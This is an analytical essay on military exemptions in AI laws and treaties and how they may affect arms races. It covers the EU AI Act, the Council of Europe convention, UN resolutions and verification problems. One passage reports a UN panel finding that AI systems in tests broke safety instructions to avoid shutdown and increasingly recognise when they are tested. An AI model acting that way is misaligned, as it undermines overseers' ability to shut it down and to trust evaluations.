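# Military exemptions from AI governance agreements and their effect on arms races

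## What a military exemption is

A military exemption is a provision in a law or treaty, or a deliberate limit on its scope, that frees military activity from duties that would otherwise apply. Most AI laws and international AI agreements have one. Critics see these exemptions as a central risk because they exclude the uses of AI over which states are most likely to compete. Defenders answer that the major military powers would not sign a broader agreement.

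The French company Mistral AI has customers on both sides of the line between civilian and military use. Synapse Medicine, which makes software for doctors, uses Mistral's models to generate treatment recommendations for individual patients. Mistral AI's *Synapse Medicine* (2026), a page that promotes the partnership, counts 300 hospitals and over 30% of French general practitioners among Synapse's users. According to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces has had a three-year framework agreement with Mistral since December 2025, which provides tools for staff work, data analysis and operational decisions. The agreement also covers bodies attached to the ministry, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral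 AI framework agreement* (2026).

Suppose the two customers run the same model, though they may well run different versions. According to the French medicines agency ANSM, the EU's Court of Justice has held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. A hospital tool that drafts a treatment plan from a patient's history looks like a medical device too. If so, it probably belongs to the "high-risk" class of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and its maker will have to show that it meets rules on risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and that these duties will not apply to AI embedded in medical devices until 2 August 2028.

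The army will still have none of these obligations in 2028, because the Act does not apply to AI systems that a company sells, or an organisation uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble, in the text that the Council of the EU published, adds that a system sold for civilian purposes is also outside the Act's scope when an army uses it, with or without modification.

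The Act still imposes some duties on the makers of general-purpose models, who must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The military exclusion, as worded in *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions AI systems but not models. Since Mistral also sells to civilians, it owes those duties whatever the ministry does with its copy. But the duties concern the model in general, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check how the army's system performs at the army's tasks.

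### Five forms of exemption

Drafters have at least five ways to leave the military out, and the choice affects who benefits and who decides where the line falls.

1. Exclusion by purpose. The AI Act's rule for military systems takes this form. It turns on what the system is for, "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a private contractor benefits as much as a ministry does. The word "exclusively" limits it: a system that a company markets for both military and civilian purposes stays inside the law.
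2. Exclusion by actor. Here the rule names bodies that it does not bind. The AI Act does this for foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI under police and judicial cooperation agreements with the EU, provided they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. A military version would name the defence ministry, and would then free everything the ministry does, payroll included.
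3. Exclusion of a whole subject. The Council of Europe's convention on AI leaves out matters of national defence altogether, with no test of who is acting or how they use the system.
4. An exception the state judges for itself. The model comes from trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. How far a tribunal may second-guess that judgment is a matter of dispute, but the wording gives the government the first say.
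5. Silence. Some laws contain no exemption because their drafters did not address defence at all. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, found this in US state law, and noted that future state rules could still reach the National Guard or domestic counterterrorism.

One law can use several of these at once. The AI Act combines its purpose test with a sentence that leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. This makes its exemption broader than a military one, because a national security exception also covers intelligence and internal security, and often lets the state decide when it applies. The limits of such an exception are hard to define. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, points out that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which the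 Act still covers. The same camera software could serve either, depending on how an official describes the threat.

### Exempt from a civilian rule, or free of all rules

The EU's AI Act does not cover armies, but other law does. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to an attack whether or not the attacker used AI to plan it. The EU's legislators relied on this when they justified the exclusion, calling public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. They justified the exclusion for national security differently, on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone.

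Armed forces also have internal rules. Cheverton notes that in the United States, separate federal regulations cover defence and national security, with different frameworks for different parts of the community. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who says that in Europe, procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems.

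The effect of an exemption depends on what replaces the civilian rule, and the substitutes are rarely equivalent. Humanitarian law governs how a force conducts an attack, but it does not require a developer to publish a summary of training data or report incidents to an outside regulator. Procurement standards may require a lot of testing, but the buyer sets them and can waive them. Few international rules address military AI specifically. In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024) reviewed a summit on responsible military AI in the Netherlands, a US political declaration and a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, all from 2023. She judged all three too limited in ambition and scope to produce a comprehensive regime. This gap is separate from the exemptions, since repealing every military exemption in civilian law would still leave states without a treaty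 on military AI.

### Why AI is harder to divide than a missile

To apply an exemption, someone must be able to tell the exempt activity from the rest. This is difficult with AI because it is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both civilian and military purposes. Besliu reports, for example, that the Spanish company Indra markets the same system for automating critical operations in defence and for modernising civil infrastructure.

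*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. A missile, by contrast, is a discrete object with few civilian uses. A military AI system may only predict when a truck will need a new part, but that still helps an army fight by keeping more of its trucks running. An agreement on "no gas" is clear enough for soldiers to follow, but "no AI" would be about as workable as a nineteenth-century promise to use no industry in war.

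Even missiles were hard to sort into nuclear and conventional. The Cold War powers were often worried about the nuclear warhead, but a treaty limited to nuclear-armed missiles would have been hard to check from outside. So several treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, including conventional ones. This worked because the larger class was still military. Doing the same with AI would limit a whole class of models or chips that hospitals also use.

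Some lines are still possible. States restricted particular products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets, without giving up chemistry. Submarines were easy to define, and CNAS argues that limits on submarines and bombers failed because of how those weapons worked in war. A narrow rule on one military use of AI might therefore succeed where a line between "civilian AI" and "military AI" would not.

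Frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, are probably the hardest systems to divide into military and civilian. A single model can write software, summarise reports and analyse images for any customer, and a buyer can adapt it after purchase. It is also easy to copy, which Csernatoni counts among the main differences from nuclear weapons. EU law has a similar category, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents.

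Regulators often identify powerful models by compute, the processing power used to train or run them, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). The Commission's guidelines use a training-compute threshold to help define a general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Compute is a useful measure because inspectors can count chips. It is less useful for policing an exemption, because a compute figure shows the size of a training run but not its purpose.

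### Rivalry and checking

In an arms race, rivals build up military capability in response to one another, so two states that both buy drones for unrelated reasons are not in one. Writers on AI use the phrase more loosely. Csernatoni, for example, applies it to companies that compete for investment in generative AI. That competition may be larger than the military one, but the companies want customers and do not risk invasion if they fall behind.

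States can end up in an arms race without wanting one. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure and prompt it to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The second condition seems to fit AI, because a government cannot easily learn whether the chips in a rival's new data centre are training a medical model, a cyber-defence tool or a targeting system.

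The usual remedy is verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check one another's compliance. CNAS points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on inspections, while the American–Soviet strategic arms agreements of the 1970s relied on each side's own means of monitoring, such as satellites. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, perhaps because its parties expected to see one another's battleships under construction.

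A guided bomb with advanced AI can look identical to one without it. If a system's legality depends on its code, a state can pass an inspection and then install a prohibited update. The access needed to reassure a rival may also reveal a weapon's weaknesses. CNAS lists four possible responses: intrusive inspection, limits on visible physical features, rules on observable behaviour, and restrictions on compute. It considers inspection a weak solution unless inspectors can detect later updates, perhaps by continuously monitoring the software.

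### The claim against exemptions, and its rival

The case that military exemptions are a central risk has three steps.

The first argument is that exempt development is less safe. A system built only for military use never goes through the AI Act's conformity assessment, and its developers may train it on classified or unrepresentative data. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking such a system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. The absence of these checks does not establish that military systems fail more often, and Gambula's point about defence standards is a direct reply to this argument.

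Second, if one state develops military AI without outside limits, its rivals assume the worst and rush to keep up, cutting back on testing. Csernatoni comes close to this view when she links the lack of rules to arms proliferation and risks to international security. Her examples of rivalry are China's 2019 defence white paper, which made AI central to the modernisation of its armed forces, and American efforts to keep advanced chips from China. These examples show competition but not that a legal exemption caused it, and both governments had settled on these policies before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

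Third, the exemption makes restraint elsewhere very hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. If two powers agree to cap the training of frontier models but leave military work out, each can move a training run to a military site or relabel the site it already uses. Inspectors who see only civilian facilities cannot rule this out. This step does not depend on the first, because inspectors would be unable to check the cap however careful military developers were. The argument would weaken if inspectors could measure total compute without learning what the military does with it.

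One part of the rival claim is that the major powers will sign nothing without exemptions. The history of arms control partly supports this. CNAS finds that a weapon's military value is the most important influence on whether states want to control it. The ban on permanently blinding lasers succeeded partly because it was narrow and let armies keep lasers that dazzle temporarily. In the landmine and cluster munition treaties, drafters wrote the exceptions that states needed into the definitions of the weapons.

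According to the same study, however, complete bans on a weapon have mostly held, while rules that allowed submarines or bombers only in some circumstances broke down in wartime. All of these treaties also bind armies, with exceptions for certain weapons. A military exemption in an AI agreement leaves out the armed forces, which is a much larger concession, so the laser ban is only a partial precedent for it.

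The other part of the rival claim is that commercial competition matters more. If companies would rush out powerful models for revenue anyway, ending the military exemption would remove a minor source of pressure and leave the main one. Cheverton, writing from the defence side in a paper sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, calls the boundaries of exemptions "porous" because civilian law shapes the tools that armies can buy. She thinks armed forces are therefore less insulated than their exemptions suggest, and that this is a problem for them. A critic of exemptions could welcome the same fact, because it means that rules on civilian models already extend partly to military use.

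Both sides could be right. The major powers might join an agreement only if it includes a military exemption, and that exemption might be why the agreement restrains them very little. If so, the important question is how far the exemption could be narrowed before those powers rejected the agreement.

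## The exemptions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI are the two main binding multinational instruments on AI. The Act's military exemption depends on a system's purpose, so the same system can be covered for one use and exempt for another, while the convention excludes defence entirely. Both also include exemptions for national security.

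### The wording of Article 2(3)

The Act's military exclusion is in Article 2(3). *Article 2 Scope*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces it with the recitals, which are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

The article first reserves the member states' powers over national security and anything else outside EU law. The main exclusion then exempts military, defence and national security systems "where and in so far" as they serve those purposes exclusively. The last sentence covers systems that stay abroad, so the Act also does not apply if an American company analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends only the results to a European defence ministry.

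The words "where and in so far" allow the exclusion to apply to some uses of a system and not others. If a company sells the same program to an army and a port authority, the Act covers the port authority's use but not the army's. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the Act also applies if anyone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily, and whoever does so should make the system comply.

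The article's military exclusion includes the word "exclusively", so the Act still applies to a product that a company markets for both military and civilian purposes. The recital's opening sentence omits the word, but a recital can't widen an exclusion that the article limits, so the article's narrower wording probably governs.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity", which extends the exemption to private contractors, is its legally weakest part. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the phrase contradicts the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on the retention of communications data, the court held that the national security exception covers only the state's own activities. EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private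 companies in a field that EU law regulates. Because the EU treaties, as the court interprets them, rank above the Act, a later judgment could narrow the phrase's scope. However, *La Quadrature du Net* concerned surveillance, and a court might treat a contract for missile guidance software differently from an order to a phone company.

Excluded systems are also exempt from the Act's outright bans. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warned during the negotiations that a government could revive a prohibited system by citing national security. Its main example was real-time face recognition in public spaces. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) interpret the final text the same way in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. They write that a state that invokes national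 security does not need a national agency's approval or an entry in a public register.

### How national security got into the clause

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Its recital tied this exclusion to the Common Foreign and Security Policy, the area of EU policy over which national governments keep the most control. Later that year, Slovenia chaired the Council, where these governments negotiate EU laws. It added national security to the exclusion and gave the justification from the EU treaties that Recital 24 still contains.

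ECNL and seven other organisations, among them EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, accepted a military exclusion in principle but wanted it limited to operations that military forces carry out under the EU's foreign and security policy. They considered the term "military purposes" too vague because it was unclear whether it would cover an army using face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. They also rejected a blanket exemption for national security, arguing that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only that purpose. Their example was Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It was nominally a national security product, but police forces allegedly also used it and abused it.

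France led several EU governments in pushing to exclude security and defence from the AI Act. According to minutes that Maggiore and her colleagues obtained, the French representative told a meeting of EU ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* also attributes the exemptions to the wishes of "a number of Member States". But the Council's formal vote on 6 December 2022 was unanimous, so no government objected strongly enough to block them.

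The demand was not new either. The reporter Luca Bertuzzi calls such exemptions "a recurring thing in EU legislation" in Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances its AI Act*. Vogiatzoglou traces almost the same wording to the member states' 2021 position on a proposed regulation about privacy in electronic communications.

The European Parliament's position contained no national security exemption, and talks on the Act's scope failed in early October 2023. Spain, which then chaired the Council, set out two possible compromises in a note to the ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The first was a short sentence, close to the treaty, that left national powers over defence and national security untouched. The second kept the full exclusion for defence but used softer wording for national security. In a further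 note of 24 November, the Council of the European Union recorded that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" on the governments' wording, and Spain proposed the second option.

The table shows how the clause changed. The text for the final talks comes from a document that Henning published in *The Member States' Wish List* on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

| Version | Purposes excluded | Must the system serve only those purposes? | Separate reservation for state powers |
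| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | None |
| Slovenian draft, 2021 | Military, national security | Yes | None |
| Council position, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security, anything else outside EU law | No | None |
| Spanish compromise, November 2023 | Military, defence, anything else outside EU law | No | Public security and national security |
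| Council text at the final talks, December 2023 | Military, defence | Yes | National security |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Military, defence, national security | Yes | National security |

Parliament got the word "exclusively" restored, and the governments got national security both excluded as a purpose and reserved as a power of the member states. The national security wording is hard to date. eucrim's *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* summarises the deal announced on 9 December 2023 and lists only military and defence systems as excluded. The Council of the European Union described the technical work of January 2024 as aligning the recitals with the articles already agreed. The negotiators probably settled the point in December and the summary left it out, though someone may have added the words during the drafting. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement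 on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a reaction to the deal, supports the earlier date because it already cited press reports that governments had pushed for a blanket exemption.

If the Act had only reserved state powers, one could still have argued, in line with the Court of Justice, that it covered private suppliers. The extra words in the adopted text expressly rule this out. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and her colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

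### Does the exclusion free a model?

The main exclusion mentions AI "systems" but not the general-purpose models that companies build them on. If it does not cover those models, their providers must still meet their separate duties, even when the customer is an army.

The Act's wording suggests that its military exemption covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place such models on the EU market. The military exemption names only systems, whereas the exemptions for scientific research and for development before sale name both systems and models. In the Council's 2022 position, the research exemption also covered only systems. Negotiators later added models to it but not to the military exemption, which they rewrote several times in the same period.

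Governments and contractors might avoid this in three ways. First, the general reservation at the start of Article 2(3) isn't limited to systems, so a government could argue that making its contractor document a classified model for regulators in Brussels interferes with its powers over national security. Second, a ministry that trains a model for its own staff may also fall outside the rules, because it hasn't placed anything on the market. Third, a contractor that delivers a finished targeting system containing its own model might argue that it supplied a system, not a model.

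Whether the duties apply therefore depends on who supplies the model and to whom. Mistral keeps its duties because it offers its models to the public. The text suggests that the duties also apply to a contractor that trains a model to order for one ministry, but a government would have a serious argument that they don't. A model that never leaves the ministry is probably outside the Act altogether.

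### A drone-vision system changes hands

Suppose a company writes software that finds people and vehicles in drone video, and its first customer is an army. Because the company develops and sells the software only for military use, the Act places no duties on the system, so it needs no conformity assessment or registration. If the company built on another firm's general-purpose model, that firm must still meet its own documentation duties. Defence procurement rules determine how thoroughly the army and the company test the software. They know how well it works, but the Act gives civilian regulators no right to learn that it exists.

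Two years later the company sells the software to a border police force. The Act applies because policing is not an excluded purpose. The system is probably high-risk, because the Act's high-risk categories include systems that detect or identify people in border management, except for checking travel documents. Parliament asked for this category during the negotiations, and the Council included it, with the exception, in its text for the final talks. Once the high-risk rules take effect (the EU postponed them in July 2026), the company will have to manage risks, document its training data and show that the system complies. That may be difficult if it trained the software on classified footage.

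The duty can also fall on the police. If the army lends its drones to the border force, the company has made no new sale, and under Recital 24 the border force should make the system comply. But the force did not build the software and may not have access to the data used to develop it.

The public would learn little about either arrangement. Under the compromise the Spanish presidency proposed in November 2023, police forces would register high-risk systems in a secure, non-public database and supply only limited information. A supervising authority could look up the drone software there, but the people being filmed could not. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes a document in which a network of senior police officers took credit for changing the Council's position on several points, including the mandatory publication of AI systems used by police.

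The company and the police also have two ways to avoid the high-risk duties. The company can assess its own product and conclude that it is not high-risk, an option criticised by Statewatch and by Maggiore and her colleagues. Or the government can call the patrols a matter of national security. That exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so it should not apply if the same drones also look for smugglers. The Court of Justice has linked national security to threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and distinguishes these from the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime. Routine border patrols look more like a response to the general risk. But the government classifies the patrols first, and people can challenge that decision only if they know about it.

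Finally, the company sells the software to a farm, which uses it to count cattle. The Act still applies, but without most of the duties, because counting livestock is not a high-risk use. If the software also steers the drone around obstacles, it may count as a safety component of an aircraft. In that case, only a few of the Act's provisions apply under Article 2(2), and most of the requirements come from aviation law.

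A buyer such as a farmer depends on the seller to learn whether a product began as a military one, but neither Article 2(3) nor Recital 24 obliges the seller to disclose this. Officials are also poorly placed to find out. Besliu reports that no single EU institution has the authority to track AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund once the projects end. A Commission spokesperson told her that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that".

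In this example, regulation increases at the border and decreases again at the farm, roughly as it should under a law based on risk. The law's weakness is that each classification starts from the purpose the seller and customer declare. Besliu asked what stops knowledge and data from leaking between the military and civilian work of companies in two EU-funded projects. One of the companies, HENSOLDT, makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft. It said no customer had used them for civilian purposes, but referred her questions about its EU-funded AI project to the project coordinator and the EU.

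### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but gives them wide freedom in how they do this. Article 3 has two paragraphs on security, which work in different ways.

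Under Article 3(2), a party may choose whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it must conduct those activities consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. Article 3(4) places national defence entirely outside the convention, with no choice for the parties and no conditions.

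The difference comes from the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty of 1949, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. Article 3(4) repeated this limit, which was already 75 years old, and is therefore weak evidence that states examined military AI and decided to leave it unregulated. The Statute has no such limit for national security, so governments had to negotiate that exemption.

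Vogiatzoglou finds the national security exemption particularly hard to justify because the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, does not exclude national security. She points out that states relying on the exemption remain liable under that treaty and under the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Someone misidentified by a security service's AI could still bring a human rights claim, though perhaps without the records that the AI convention would otherwise have required the state to keep.

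The convention's negotiators, who included several states from outside Europe, disagreed mainly over whether it should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to bind only public authorities by default, while the European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted companies included. Under the compromise, each party declares how it will deal with the private sector. The Commission had much less reason to oppose the national security exemption, because the EU's own governments were demanding the same exemption in the AI Act. Civil society groups opposed both concessions and asked for a treaty without blanket exemptions for security, defence or business.

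The convention adds little to the Act in the case of the drone software. It does not cover the army's use, which is a matter of national defence. It covers the border police's use unless their government invokes national security, and it created no court to review that decision. Whether the farm's supplier has any duties depends on how its government chose to apply the convention to private companies.

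The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the convention on the first day, but signing does not commit a state to apply it. The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

### The case for exemption, and the replies

Governments defend the exemptions mainly on grounds of sovereignty. The EU has only the powers that its members gave it, and they kept national security for themselves. Voters also most need to hold a government responsible for its decisions about war, and a government can't answer for an army whose equipment depends on a market regulator's approval. ECNL replies that the Act sets minimum standards for products and leaves security policy alone. It cites *La Quadrature du Net*, where the court held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. This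 is a strong answer for surveillance software that a police force might also buy but a weaker one for weapons, and ECNL's own amendment left military operations outside the Act.

Secrecy is a more practical concern. A conformity file for the drone software would describe what the camera misses in different weather and at different distances, and an enemy with that file would know how to hide. Even a register of systems would show what a country is buying. The Act's rules for police suggest a middle course, with a closed register, limited entries and protection for sensitive operational data. If that is good enough for counter-terrorism police, secrecy seems to justify restricting access more than exempting military systems entirely. A defender of the exemption could fairly answer that foreign intelligence services will try harder to steal a file on an air defence system than one on a police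 system.

Recital 24 presents public international law as the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Rules for consumer and workplace products are meant to keep systems safe for the people they affect. A weapon is supposed to harm some of those people, so its rules need to limit whom it may harm and how much, which humanitarian law was written to do. ECNL accepted much of this reasoning and called the Slovenian presidency's version of the recital a good starting point, though it wanted explicit references to humanitarian and human rights law. The argument leaves open whether humanitarian law fills the gap left by the exemption, and it does not extend to domestic intelligence work, where there is no armed conflict for humanitarian law to govern.

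The remaining argument is that the Act binds those who sell or use AI in the EU, while rivals such as Russia and China have no matching obligations. An army at war may need to change its drone software within weeks to defeat new jamming. If each major change needed a new assessment, the enemy would gain the time the assessment took. European officials already feel behind. Besliu reports that the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told a summit in January 2026 that the EU trails the United States and China in investment. Some commentators think even the present exclusion does too little. Encompass' *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* calls the attempt to exempt only military systems "easier said than done".

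ECNL answers that the Act's requirements are very basic and mostly ensure that systems are accurate, robust and secure and work as specified, which any army would want. But the objection is about delay as much as content, and ECNL doesn't address delay. A better reply is that the fear that rivals won't show the same restraint justifies an exemption in a regional law, but much less in a treaty those rivals have joined. The Council of Europe convention doesn't test this, since neither Russia nor China took part in the negotiations.

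The critics' main complaint, which none of the four arguments addresses, is that AI tools cross the boundary between exempt and regulated uses. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that some European companies develop military AI while also supplying law enforcement, which has exemptions of its own. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi described a "continuous demand" to adapt security technology to other fields, with tools for detecting terrorists ending up being used to monitor street activism. ECNL doubts that developers will distinguish software for investigating a drug gang from software for investigating a bomb threat. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, concludes that the EU should regulate dual-use applications directly.

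Defenders of the exemption can point out that Recital 24 already brings a system back into scope when its use changes, and that market incentives may also limit the exemption's effect. Vogiatzoglou expects few companies to profit from a separate version that only security agencies can buy, and thinks the exception may function "more as a power play" than as a working rule. This is plausible for software with a large civilian market, but less so for military products, which often have a defence ministry as their only major customer.

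Lawyers also disagree about how much protection remains without the Act. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and her colleagues that the exemptions will have little impact because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches AI law and ethics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that such oversight mostly starts after a violation. The exemptions remove the Act's checks on high-risk systems, which take place before the systems are sold.

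## Exemptions in United Nations texts and national AI rules

The EU and the Council of Europe put their exemptions into binding instruments. The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations, but they also exclude military AI. This exclusion limits what UN scientists may study and what governments discuss at meetings on AI, but it doesn't free armies from any legal duties, because the resolutions create none. National exemptions do affect legal duties, but most rules for powerful models outside the EU are weak, so exemptions from them change little.

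### The "non-military domain"

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution excludes military AI in the definition of its central term. In the draft text, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems are, for the purpose of the resolution, systems "in the non-military domain". Every later paragraph that uses the term therefore excludes military systems without mentioning them.

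The resolution doesn't specify whether "domain" refers to a system's purpose or to its user. A diagnostic tool in a military hospital has a medical purpose and a military user, so it could count as either military or non-military. The phrase also doesn't mention national security. On its face, the exclusion therefore doesn't apply to AI used by police or a civilian intelligence agency, which makes it narrower than the EU's.

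Six months later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. It included promises to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Diplomats expanded the military exclusion while negotiating the terms of both bodies during 2025.

An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), described only the Compact's own commitments as belonging to the non-military domain. The next version, which the United Nations dates to June, applied the limit to the new resolution, which "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. A scientist could still have argued that this did not restrict what the Panel later chose to study. The July draft removed this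 argument by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The UN General Assembly kept that wording in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted as resolution 79/325 on 26 August.

Over the same weeks the negotiators also weakened the Dialogue's possible outcome. Under the June draft, the outcome would have been a further General Assembly resolution on AI governance. In July this became a declaration for governments to negotiate, and in the adopted text it is a round of consultations "to agree on common understandings". So even if a government raised military AI at the Dialogue, there would be no negotiated document to put it in.

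The limit to the non-military domain appears only in the preamble, while the paragraph that gives the Panel its task refers to the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence" without qualification. The Panel could argue that the second passage takes precedence and lets it examine military AI. It probably won't, because the United Nations already states on the Panel's web page that it will examine AI in the non-military domain, and because the Panel depends on the governments that wrote the limit. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in 2027.

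### What the scientific panel cannot report

The Panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it, and its members include nationals of the United States, China and Russia. Few other bodies bring together scientists from all three countries to write a common assessment of AI, so the Panel is well suited to examining military risks that each country suspects the others of hiding.

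The Panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), shows that its mandate still allows findings relevant to military use. The Panel concluded that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals by themselves, will not violate their instructions. It noted that in laboratory tests, systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. These findings concern the models themselves, so they should worry military users as much as civilian ones.

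The Panel can't examine military uses of the same model. If an army builds a system on it that suggests targets, the Panel may describe the model's tendency to state false information confidently, but not how often the targeting system confuses an ambulance with an armoured vehicle, or whether officers catch the error. Nor may it examine a defence ministry that shortens its safety tests because it fears a rival state, though it may examine a company that does so to beat a competitor. Such behaviour by defence ministries is central to the argument over exemptions.

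The Panel's figures on computing power have the same limit. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. To judge how this affects a military balance, a reader would need to know what share of these machines is used for military work. The Panel can count the machines because most have civilian uses, but its mandate prevents it from examining that share.

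Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The Panel warns in its summary that AI may let "novice private actors" cause harm through cyberattacks and biotechnology. A military hacking unit falls outside the Panel's mandate even if it uses the same model as those actors, while a civilian spy agency that does identical work arguably falls inside it. If the Panel wants to keep governments' support, it has good reason not to test whether its mandate covers such agencies.

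The military exemption may matter less than it seems to, because the Assembly asked the Panel to synthesise existing research, and armies classify much of the relevant information. Even with a wider mandate, the Panel would have no access to test results for a secret weapon. But it could have collected public information, such as reported accidents and procurement documents, and told governments how limited the evidence is. The UN does discuss military AI elsewhere, but those talks have no standing scientific body like the Panel. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly first took up the subject in 2024, and the research institute SIPRI judges that many of the conversations remain exploratory.

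### An exclusion that did not win agreement

The UN's recent votes show that the major powers may refuse to join an agreement even if it includes a military exemption, though defenders of exemptions argue that these powers will not join without one.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States voted against, and its representative registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "with sovereignty in mind", the United Nations reported. The Panel had no authority over the American military and could only publish non-binding assessments, so the military exclusion had already answered the most obvious objection about sovereignty.

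The split was wider in November, when Russia brought a draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue to the Second Committee, the Assembly's economic and financial committee. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN press release, reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

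The Russian draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI. Vedomosti reports in *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) that the draft explicitly excludes military use, and that its drafters call for preventing a handful of companies and states from monopolising AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The same outlet reports that Russia's UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, so the exclusion protects Russia's existing position without requiring any concession.

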